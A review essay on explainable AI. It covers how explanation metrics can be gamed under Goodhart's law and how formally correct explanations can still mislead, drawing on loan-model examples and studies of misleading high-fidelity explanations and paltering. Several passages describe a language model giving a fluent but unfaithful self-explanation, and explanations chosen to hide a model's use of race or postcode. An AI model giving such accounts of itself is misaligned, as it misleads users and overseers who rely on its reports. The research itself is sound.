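# Explanation Metrics and Misleading Explanations: How an Account of an AI Model Can Meet Formal Criteria and Still Mislead Its Users

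## Explanations of AI models, the scores they get, and Goodhart's law

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why an AI model produced its output. A modern neural network computes its output using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why one person got a loan and another did not. The wish for explanations is older than such networks. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace it to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s that had an explanation component. Today engineers use explanations to find faults in models, regulators may ask for them, and companies give them to customers.

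Researchers mostly judge explanations of AI models by formal criteria, which are precisely stated conditions or scores that they can check without asking a human reader. An explanation can meet such a criterion and still mislead, meaning that an ordinary reader comes away with a false belief about the model. This can happen even when nobody is trying to do well on the criterion. The gap between meeting the criterion and informing readers accurately tends to widen once people or training processes optimize for the score, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

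### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank has a model that uses four facts about each loan applicant: monthly income, monthly debt payments, years in the current job, and postcode. The model is a neural network, but its behaviour matches a simple rule that the bank's staff cannot see. The rule adds two points for each thousand of income and subtracts two for each thousand of debt payments. It adds one point for five or more years in the job and subtracts three for an address in certain listed postcodes. The bank lends at five points or more. One applicant earns 3,000 a month, pays 500 a month on her debts, started her job two years ago and lives in a listed postcode. She gets 6 − 1 + 0 − 3 = 2 points, and the bank turns her down.

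A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The average applicant, say, earns 4,000, pays 500 on debts, has held a job for more than five years and lives outside the listed postcodes, and so scores 8 points. Compared with this applicant, our applicant loses two points for her income, one for her short time in the job and three for her postcode. Debt contributes nothing. These contributions add up to the six-point difference between the two scores.

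A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output. For example, a bank's model refuses a woman a loan that it would have approved if her income had been 4,500. It would also have approved the loan at her present income if she had a different postcode. The refusal therefore has at least two counterfactual explanations. The first gives the impression that the bank refused her because of her income, and the second that it refused her because of where she lives.

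A sufficient reason is a minimal set of input features whose values alone guarantee the output. Here the set is her income and postcode, because with those two fixed, even an applicant with no debts and twenty years in the job reaches only four points.

The fourth kind describes which parts of the network compute what. An engineer might find a unit that switches on for the listed postcodes and lowers the final score by three. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

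The last kind of explanation is a language model's own account of itself. If the bank asked a chatbot to decide on the application and give a reason, the chatbot might reject it and write a fluent sentence about insufficient income, whether or not income had anything to do with the decision.

Feature attribution, the first kind, is widely used in practice. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques for it.

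### Properties and the metrics that stand in for them

People want explanations of AI models to have several properties, including clarity and faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually drives the model's output. To compare two explanation methods, a researcher needs a metric, a formula that turns a property into a number. A metric for clarity might count the features shown, with fewer being better. A popular way to measure faithfulness is to delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's confidence falls. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) stress that the step from property to metric is neither unique nor exact, so several metrics can target the same property and lead to different conclusions.

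In the loan model, for example, replacing the applicant's income with the average, 4,000, raises her total from two points to four. Under a metric based on the points, income is important, so the attribution scores well for giving it a sizeable number. But the bank still refuses the loan at four points, so under a metric based on the decision, income is irrelevant and the same attribution scores worse. Neither formula contains a mistake, but the metrics disagree because "faithful" doesn't specify whether the attribution should explain the points or the refusal.

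*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight published ways of measuring faithfulness and likewise traces the problem to the concept itself. It argues that "faithfulness" names a common relation between model and explanation but doesn't fully specify it, so anyone designing a metric has to make substantive choices. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of heat maps that mark the influential parts of an image. Researchers have tested these by scrambling the model, altering the image and retraining the model, and a method can pass one test and fail another. Some tests also have loopholes. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out that one test for language models gives full marks to an explanation that repeats the entire input word for word.

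### Three levels of evaluation

How much this matters depends on whether researchers check the metrics against tests with people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of evaluation that the field still uses.

In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, experts do the real task. For the bank, loan officers would review real applications using the explanations, and the researcher would count how many of the model's errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how well human-written explanations help with the same task.

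Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but gives them a simpler task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In a third exercise, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

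Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed score and no human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or score being used, and perhaps also when a method was immature or human experiments would be unethical. They also noted that once a researcher has formalised a proxy, "the challenge is squarely an optimization problem".

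Researchers adopted the computed scores more readily than the condition. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These percentages are rough, since the researchers checked only 25 answers by hand and agreed with the model on 88% of them, but the difference is far too large for that to matter.

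Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that 128 of 18,254 papers in a large database, or 0.7%, tested an explanation method on people. This figure is probably too low. Their search only picked up papers whose title or abstract mentioned human testing in certain phrasings, so it would have missed user studies described only in the body of a paper. They reply that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would still be only 7%. An earlier review of 300 papers, which they cite, put the share at one in five. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left out the conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

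The share of papers that report a user study depends a good deal on which papers are searched and what is counted as a study, but no count comes near half. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of the papers said that explanations serve users, though most had run no user study. Some of the existing studies are also of little use. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not give the number of participants, and many asked people little more than whether they thought the method was explainable. A yes to that question is evidence of plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems, but an unfaithful explanation can also be very convincing.

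### Goodhart's law

Computed scores determine the outcome of most comparisons between explanation methods. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that all tend to be called Goodhart's law.

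The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. Someone who picks the option with the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happened to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidate is usually not the best player.

Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G + noise, where G is the true quality and M the metric. Let G and the noise be independent, each following the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then enter M on exactly equal terms, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

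E[G | M] = M/2

Now let 100 explanation methods compete. The variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The winning method therefore scores about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 on the metric, and its true quality is about 1.8. The rest is luck. The same sum for other numbers of competitors gives:

| Methods compared | Winner's score M | Winner's true quality G | Quality of the truly best method |
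|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Choosing by the metric still helps here. A method picked at random has an expected quality of 0, and the winner's true quality keeps rising as more methods compete. However, the amount by which the score overstates the winner's quality also grows. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount the scores, which in this case means halving them. Halving the scores corrects the estimate but doesn't change the ranking, so the same method wins.

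One example from explanation research is work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features that researchers hope to interpret. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), researchers justify each new design by a small gain in a shared set of proxy scores, and later work builds on the design that scored best. When the scores are noisy, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones.

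El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between M and G among the top scorers only. With normal noise, it falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Heavy-tailed noise, where errors are occasionally enormous, can do much more harm. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true quality has, the correlation among top scorers turns negative. In one of their settings, with quality confined between 0 and 1, stricter selection at first raises the expected quality of what gets chosen, then lowers it until selection does no better than choosing at random, because by then extremely high scores are almost always due to extreme errors. These results mostly assume that the noise is independent of the quality, an assumption that Majka and El-Mhamdi later dropped in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart’s law*.

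Extremal Goodhart is a different failure, in which a metric tracks quality well enough in ordinary cases but stops doing so when selection for high scores leads to unusual ones. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe how this could happen to a deletion score for images. Normally, if the model's confidence falls when someone masks the highlighted pixels, those pixels probably mattered. But a method could score very well by highlighting pixels whose removal lowers confidence because it leaves a picture unlike anything in the training data.

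In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone changes the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not improve it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) report a possible case in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word into a question, checked whether it changed the language model's decision, and rewarded explanations that mentioned the word if and only if it had changed the decision. However, they checked which words changed decisions only once, before training. As they acknowledge, some of the improvement in their faithfulness score may come from the model's decisions shifting to match those old results, rather than from more faithful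 explanations. They did not measure how much.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan request. This explanation is valid, but the lender withholds a second counterfactual, that she would have got the loan if she were a man. The bank in our running case could do the same by citing the income of 4,500 and not mentioning the postcode.

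### Where the pressure comes from

This happens only when somebody or something selects by the score. Researchers do so when they choose between methods. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77% proposed a new method, and a new method usually has to beat the old ones at something. This can distort a field even when everyone acts in good faith. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that work on sparse autoencoders had mainly optimised one trade-off, between using few features and reconstructing the network's activity accurately. On a wider set of tests, one family of designs was slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating features from one another, so anyone ranking designs by reconstruction alone would have ranked it lower.

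Training can optimize explanations for a score directly, which applies much stronger pressure. *DeepFaith* (2025) scores candidate explanations on ten faithfulness metrics, filters them using thresholds on all ten, and trains a network on those that remain. Ten metrics are presumably harder to game than one, but they don't protect against errors that all ten share. Cheah and colleagues included a score in the reward, measuring the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned that word. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.66, with similar results on some tasks outside the training data. The gain looks at least partly real. The explanations also got shorter, which Cheah and colleagues interpret as a cautious strategy, since a shorter explanation is less likely to mention a word that played no role.

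The remaining pressure comes from whoever provides the explanation. A lender that can generate many valid counterfactuals can choose which to show, and outsiders will struggle to notice if it cherry-picks. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that even an auditor with full access to the procedure that generates the explanations may be unable to tell a cherry-picked counterfactual from an ordinary one. The usual quality metrics measure how close the changed input is to the original, how realistic it is and how few features differ. Cherry-picking often shifts these scores less than they already vary among valid counterfactuals. The two counterfactuals for our loan applicant each change a single feature, so counting changed features would not help the auditor detect that the bank had withheld one.

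## How a correct explanation can mislead

The bank truthfully tells our applicant that an income of 4,500 would have got her the loan. She may still conclude that her address had nothing to do with the refusal, which is false. The error is in what she infers from the explanation, and the usual scores for counterfactuals don't measure that.

### Correct, faithful, plausible and misleading

An explanation is formally correct when it meets a stated formal criterion. The criterion has to be named because the same explanation can meet one and fail another. For example, the bank's counterfactual meets the criterion that the changed input must produce a different output, but it would fail one that requires the explanation to list every single-feature change that could reverse the decision.

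"Faithful" and "plausible" are looser terms, and researchers have often confused them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning and act on it.

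Even a useful explanation can be unfaithful. In another of their invented cases, a system's highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right times and make better decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so asking people for their opinion only measures plausibility. This is sensible advice for measuring faithfulness, but the resulting score doesn't measure what readers will conclude from the explanation.

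An explanation is misleading if it leads a reader, reasoning in an ordinary way, to a false belief about the model that bears on the reader's question. A false explanation doesn't mislead readers who recognize that it is false. An incomplete explanation need not mislead either, since every explanation shorter than the model leaves something out and most omissions are harmless. Our applicant loses nothing if the bank doesn't mention her debts, because they are average and made no difference. An incomprehensible explanation, such as a printout of the network's millions of numbers, doesn't mislead most readers because it gives them no new beliefs.

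Dishonesty depends on the provider's intent, but an explanation can mislead even when the provider is honest. Ehsan and Riedl (2021) coined the term "explainability pitfalls" for the harmful effects that explanations can have without anyone intending to manipulate the user.

### An income rule for a postcode model

Suppose that a second bank has a cruder model. Out of 1,000 applicants it rejects exactly the 400 who live in certain postcodes, and no other fact affects its output. The bank's explanation reads "rejected if income is low". Most people in those postcodes happen to be poor, so the rule fits the decisions well:

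| | Low income | Higher income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed postcodes (model rejects) | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Other postcodes (model approves) | 20 | 580 | 600 |

The rule gives the same output as the model for the 380 poorer applicants in the listed postcodes and the 580 better-paid applicants elsewhere. Its fidelity, the share of inputs on which a simple stand-in matches the model's output, is therefore 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. Yet a higher income would not have changed any of the 400 rejections.

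Suppose all 400 rejected applicants believed the explanation and raised their incomes. The rule would predict that they all get loans, but the model would reject every one of them again, so the rule's fidelity would fall from 96% to 58%. The high score depended on a correlation between income and postcode, which would weaken once people acted on what the rule seemed to imply.

Whether the rule misleads depends on what the reader wants to know. It works well for a branch manager who only wants to forecast which of next month's applications will fail. As long as the applicants stay similar, the rule is right in 96% of cases, compared with 60% for guessing "approved" every time. But it is useless to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change, and dangerous for an auditor who asks whether the model treats neighbourhoods differently. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen,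 Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that readers have different questions. A doctor mostly wants the right diagnosis, whereas a loan applicant may want to know where the model goes wrong in order to appeal, and an auditor wants to know whether it complies with the law.

Whether an explanation misled a reader also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. If an applicant thought there was a 50% chance that a higher income would get her the loan, and raised her estimate to 90% after reading the rule, the rule misled her. An applicant who was 95% sure both before and after reading it would have the same false belief, but he wouldn't have got it from the explanation. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher needs a comparison group that sees no explanation.

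### A test with law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, formalized this kind of case and then tested it on people. They write B for the model and E for the explanation, which is itself a simple model. L(E, B) is the average disagreement between the two, so fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). They define an explanation as misleading if the user's decision to trust or distrust the model after seeing E differs from the correct decision, which covers both unjustified trust and unjustified distrust. The definition does not compare this decision with the one the user would have made without E, so a user who would have trusted a bad model anyway still counts as misled.

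They prove that even perfect fidelity does not prevent this. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the data. The user accepts x₁ as a basis for decisions but objects to x₂, which might be race. The model outputs 1 whenever x₂ is zero or more, and the explanation outputs 1 whenever x₁ is zero or more. The two agree on every case in the data, so the fidelity is 100%, but the explanation never mentions the feature the model uses.

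Real features rarely match so neatly, so a second theorem allows for some slack. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that users trust a model if its explanation includes the features they want, leaves out the ones they object to, and reaches some minimum fidelity. For a model that users would reject if they could see inside it, a misleading explanation is then sure to exist whenever

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

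Here E is the best simple explanation of any kind, and ε₊ is the largest disagreement that users will tolerate. The term ε_R is the disagreement between B and the best model that avoids the objectionable features, and ε_A is the extra error from explaining that substitute in acceptable terms.

The postcode rule explains the postcode model perfectly, so L(E, B) = 0. The best substitute that ignores postcodes is the income rule, which disagrees with the model 4% of the time, so ε_R = 0.04. The income rule is simple enough to be its own explanation, so ε_A = 0. The left side is therefore 0.08, and the theorem guarantees a misleading explanation for any user satisfied with 92% fidelity. This guarantee is conservative, because the income rule reaches 96% fidelity.

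For the experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. They asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted the model to use were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. They trained it on data about defendants released on bail, and its predictions were correct for 83% of the defendants whose data was held back for testing.

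Next they generated three explanations of this model, each a short set of if-then rules. Forty-one of the students each saw one of these explanations or the model's own rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
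| Explanation 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten students (9.1% is presumably one out of eleven), which is too few to make much of the difference between 70% and 88%. But the gap between roughly one in ten and eight in ten is too large to put down to chance. The students' reasons fit these results, as they mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared. Users could hardly have spotted the problem from the fidelity scores, because the explanation that revealed the use of race and gender scored highest by only 0.7 percentage points over the one that misled students most.

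The researchers set out to produce misleading explanations, so the study shows that high-fidelity explanations can mislead but gives little evidence of how often they do. They also asked the students about their willingness to deploy a bail model rather than about their beliefs. Every group saw an explanation, so the students might have trusted a model just as much without one.

A small follow-up suggests that letting readers ask their own questions helps. Six other students from the same pool could query the explanation system, for instance about how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people is very few, but the result makes sense because these students could ask about what they cared about.

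### When every word is true

The income rule is wrong about 40 applicants, so it is arguably a poor example of a correct explanation. Strictly true explanations can also mislead.

Suppose a loan model approves anyone who has a high income or high savings. An applicant has both, gets her loan, and asks why. The explanation reads "high income was enough". This is a sufficient reason, because the model approves everyone with a high income. She concludes that she needed the high income. When her pay falls the following year, she doesn't apply again, although the model would have approved her on her savings alone.

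The criterion forces the omission because a sufficient reason has to be minimal. It can't contain both income and savings, since either one could be removed without changing the guarantee. The bank could have avoided the mistake by giving both sufficient reasons or a counterfactual. Turning this approval into a rejection requires lowering both features, so a counterfactual would have included both.

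A sensible person may read "enough" as "necessary" because people often understand more than the words state. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of how they do this. He coined the term "implicature", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* (2005) defines as "something meant, implied, or suggested distinct from what is said". Grice thought that people in conversation generally cooperate and expect others to do the same. The encyclopedia entry *Conversational Implicature* sets out the four maxims he used to describe this cooperation. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

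A listener can then draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. The applicant asked why she got the loan and heard only about her income. She infers that her savings would not have been enough on their own, because a cooperative loan officer would have mentioned it if they were, since that is the kind of thing she wanted to know. People make such inferences constantly without noticing, and with human speakers they are usually correct.

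The applicant's inference fails here because it relies on the rules of conversation, and nobody decided that savings weren't worth mentioning. A program that searches for sufficient reasons may return the first one it finds, and then the omission of savings carries no information.

People can exploit the same habit on purpose. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied paltering, which means actively using true statements to create a false impression. It differs from an ordinary lie because the statements are true, and from a lie of omission because the deceiver says something instead of staying silent.

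In one of their experiments, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The students knew the buyer's company built homes, and they asked whether the buyer planned to develop the land commercially. The buyer did, and followed a script to either admit it, lie, or palter by saying "We have only ever developed residential property before."

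After the honest answer, 92% of the sellers correctly believed that the buyer was planning commercial development, compared with 8% after the palter and 3% after the lie. The prices sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the honest answer, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. Before they learned the truth, sellers trusted the palterers about as much as they trusted the honest buyers.

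Francesca Gino, a co-author of this paper, has been accused of falsifying data in other work. She denies the allegations. Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a record of where the data in her joint papers came from, lists replies from the other four authors. Three say she had no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know.

The palter was true, but this gave the sellers almost no protection. They had asked about this piece of land, so they took a remark about the company's history as an answer to their question. The researchers had chosen the buyer's words to mislead, so the 8% does not estimate how often people understand correct explanations. A bank that cited our first applicant's income to hide the role of her postcode would be paltering in the same way. A program that leaves out savings would not be paltering, but its reader ends up in much the same position.

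### The argument and two replies to it

The examples all have the same structure, which can be written as a short argument:

1. A formal criterion constrains the relation between an explanation and a model.
2. What a reader believes after reading the explanation also depends on what the reader infers from it.
3. The criterion does not constrain that inference.
4. So meeting the criterion does not rule out that the reader ends up with a false belief.

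One can check the first and third premises against the formula for fidelity, 1 − L(E, B). The formula has no term for the reader, so the same explanation of the same model gets the same score whether a statistician or a first-time borrower reads it.

Several sources support the second premise. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) separates the evidence an explanation method produces from people's interpretation of it, and argues that evidence has no inherent meaning. To show how much readers contribute, Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with the model's category for sports, but nothing about whether the model is right, because judging that requires some idea of what basketball is. Human readers bring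 such knowledge to an explanation, along with some beliefs that are wrong.

The argument shows only that formally correct explanations can mislead. Whether they usually do is a question for experiments, and the criteria still have some value. Each explanation has a scope, which is the set of conclusions it supports. The income rule supports forecasts about similar applicants but not advice on how to get a loan. Readers go wrong when they draw conclusions outside the scope, and neither the explanation nor its score indicates where the scope ends.

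Defenders of formal criteria can reply that the criterion was incomplete and that adding what was missing would fix it. Jacovi and Goldberg attempt roughly this in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They examine language models in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers commonly accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input.

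Jacovi and Goldberg show how this can go wrong with an invented film review, whose writer calls the film an interesting history of Iran and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector has learned a strong association between the word "Iran" and negative reviews. It has also learned from examples of words people highlight as reasons, and people avoid highlighting a country's name. So when "Iran" has already determined the label, the selector chooses "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". The explanation meets the accepted definition of faithfulness. But a reader will think the model overreacted to one harmless word, when it would have given the opposite answer if the film had been about Hawaii.

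They propose a stricter criterion, aligned faithfulness, which also requires the process behind the explanation to match what readers think it is. To meet it, they reverse the order of the steps. The model first classifies the whole text, the selector then picks out some words, and a final step checks that these words alone produce the same output. This is an improvement because the selector can no longer determine the output without readers realizing it.

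But "high income was enough" passes this stricter procedure. The model decides using all the facts, the selector picks out income, and income alone produces the same approval. The applicant still concludes that she needed a high income. Jacovi and Goldberg guarantee only that the highlighted part supports the decision, not that it includes everything that did. They list both claims among those that people might reasonably read into a highlight. Some of the other claims contradict each other, such as that the model selected the words before deciding and that it selected them afterwards, so no single procedure can satisfy every reader.

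Extending a criterion can therefore close any gap that someone has noticed. Closing every gap would require knowing every conclusion that readers tend to draw, and Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these expectations depend on the model, the task and the user. Finding out what readers expect requires asking them. A criterion that includes asking people may well be better, but it is no longer formal, because a formal criterion is by definition one that can be checked without a human reader.

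The other reply is that the mistake is the reader's own, since nobody told the applicant that her income was necessary and logic did not license her to infer it. This reply has some merit, because the definition of "misleading" covers only ordinary reasoning, so a reader who overlooks a minus sign has not been misled by the explanation. But reading "enough" as "necessary" is a different kind of mistake, because it relies on an assumption that people need in order to talk to each other.

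The negotiation experiment is also evidence against blaming carelessness, because careless sellers would have misunderstood the honest buyers too, and hardly any sellers did. General warnings do not seem to reliably prevent people from being misled. Lakkaraju and Bastani told all their participants beforehand that the explanations showed only correlations, and most of those who saw the explanations that left out race and gender trusted the model anyway.

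People who have been misled this way don't accept the excuse either. In an online experiment with 155 participants, Rogers and colleagues described the land sale and then revealed what the buyer had known. On a seven-point scale of how unethical each answer was, participants gave the palter 4.3, the outright lie 4.6 and the honest answer 3.2. The difference between the palter and the lie could easily be due to chance. Deciding who is to blame also doesn't change what the reader believes. An applicant who spends a year raising her income will get the same refusal from the postcode model, whoever was at fault.

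### Sorting failures by intention and by source

The bank with the postcode model might not know that its income rule misleads, or it might have chosen the rule because it misleads. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) uses this difference to classify deceptive explanations. Unintentional deception comes from the limitations of an explanation method or from human factors such as cognitive biases. Intentional deception can be fabrication, concealment or manipulation. In the loan examples, a bank that invented a reason would be fabricating, and one that withheld the postcode counterfactual would be concealing.

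Tekkesinoglu places cases on two scales, one for the degree of intent and one for the degree of action, and argues that a simple division into innocent and guilty misses a large grey area. Much of that area consists of people who know about a method's limitations and ignore or exploit them. The bank's analysts might realise that a rule based on income can stand in for one based on postcodes, and keep using their usual software because the results look respectable. They would have fabricated nothing, and an auditor would find it very hard to tell their choice of method from one made in good faith. This seems a more realistic worry than outright fabrication, because it takes little effort and is easy to deny.

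*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) sorts failures by where they arise rather than by intention. System-specific failures lie in the model or the explanation method. The prediction may be wrong or the explanation unfaithful, and the paper uses "misleading" only for these two cases, a much narrower meaning than in this report. The parts of a single explanation can also conflict, two similar applicants can get quite different explanations, or two methods can disagree about the same decision.

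User-specific failures are those that remain when the prediction is accurate and the explanation is faithful. The format may not suit the user, as with doctors who received lists of important features but would have preferred to see alternative diagnoses. The content may conflict with what an expert already knows, which can lead the expert to reject an accurate prediction. Cognitive biases may also distort what people infer. For example, people tend to find longer explanations more plausible and to overestimate how much they understand.

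"High income was enough" would have to go in this last group, since the prediction was right and the explanation true. But it seems wrong to call the applicant's inference a bias when the same inference serves her well in nearly every conversation. Bove and colleagues recognise that some failures come from a mismatch between components that each work properly on their own, which describes her case better.

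Their typology also depends on what counts as faithful. They treat explanation methods that compute a fixed formula as faithful by design, on the grounds that such methods always meet their mathematical objective. This equates faithfulness with formal correctness, so any resulting false belief must count as the user's failure. Jacovi and Goldberg would object, since they hold that the claim that a method is faithful by design is unproven until someone tests it.

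## What people conclude from correct explanations

It is hard to test how often correct explanations leave people with false beliefs, because nobody knows for certain what the correct explanation of a real model is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the data and the model.

### Heatmaps with a known amount of error

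The researchers generated curves of 200 points, each a random wiggle with one bump added at a random place. The bump was 30 points wide and went either up (Class A) or down (Class B). The wiggles had peaks and valleys about the same size as the bump, so the bump was hard to pick out by eye. Participants believed that an AI was sorting the curves into the two classes, but there was no AI. Its supposed answers were the true labels, so the researchers knew that every answer depended only on the bump.

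Each curve came with a heatmap marking the part that had supposedly mattered to the AI. In one group the heatmap covered the bump exactly, apart from noise the researchers added to make it resemble the output of real attribution methods. For the other three groups they moved the highlighted region sideways, so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the bump. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same in all four groups.

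The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, seeing its actual answer each time, and then for another 20 without feedback. This task is called forward simulation, and random guessing would get 50% right. Finally, they described in their own words what pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the bump | People | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule | Named a wrong rule | Named no rule |
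|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

People with fully correct heatmaps did 14.6 percentage points better than people whose heatmaps were 70% correct (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a small gain. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made little or no difference, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten points or more (two extra mistakes in twenty).

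Baer and colleagues see a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors in the heatmap no longer matter. They may be right, but the flat stretch at the bottom is weak evidence for it. At 70%, people's accuracy was already within five points of random guessing, so it had little room to fall further. In the two steps before that, it fell by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points. A steady decline that stopped at 50% because people were then guessing at random would have produced nearly identical numbers.

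The averages also combine two different groups. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others did no better than chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. So worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than making everybody slightly less accurate.

People who predicted well did not always understand the rule. Of the 23 who did predict well, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the nine may have known more than they could express, because a squiggle is hard to describe in words. Among the 28 who predicted less well, 22 named a wrong rule, such as the overall trend of the curve or how much it varied.

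### Misled or merely uninformed?

An explanation misleads only if it causes the reader's false belief. This experiment can't establish the cause, because every group saw a heatmap, and people who looked at forty random curves without one might well have come up with theories about trends too. The correct heatmap also gave participants only part of what they needed. It marked where the bump was, but they had to work out from the feedback that an upward bump meant one class and a downward bump the other.

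Of the 51 people who saw a fully correct heatmap, 37 could not name the rule, and most of them didn't realize this. Only six of the 37 offered no rule, and 59% of the whole group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although only 27% could say what it was doing. In the 70% and 55% groups, whose predictions were barely better than a coin toss, 40% and 37% still said they understood it. Baer and colleagues can't tell whether these two groups did badly because their heatmaps contained too little information or because the heatmaps drew their attention away from the bump.

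The artificial set-up limits how far these results generalize. The rule was simple, the errors were all of one kind, and participants could not use prior knowledge. A loan officer reading an attribution already knows a lot about income and debt, which could help her notice errors or lead her to fill gaps with her own assumptions.

### Earlier comparisons of scores with human performance

Two studies from 2021 found hardly any link between the correctness of explanations and their usefulness. They tested whether existing attribution methods with better automatic scores helped people more, rather than controlling correctness.

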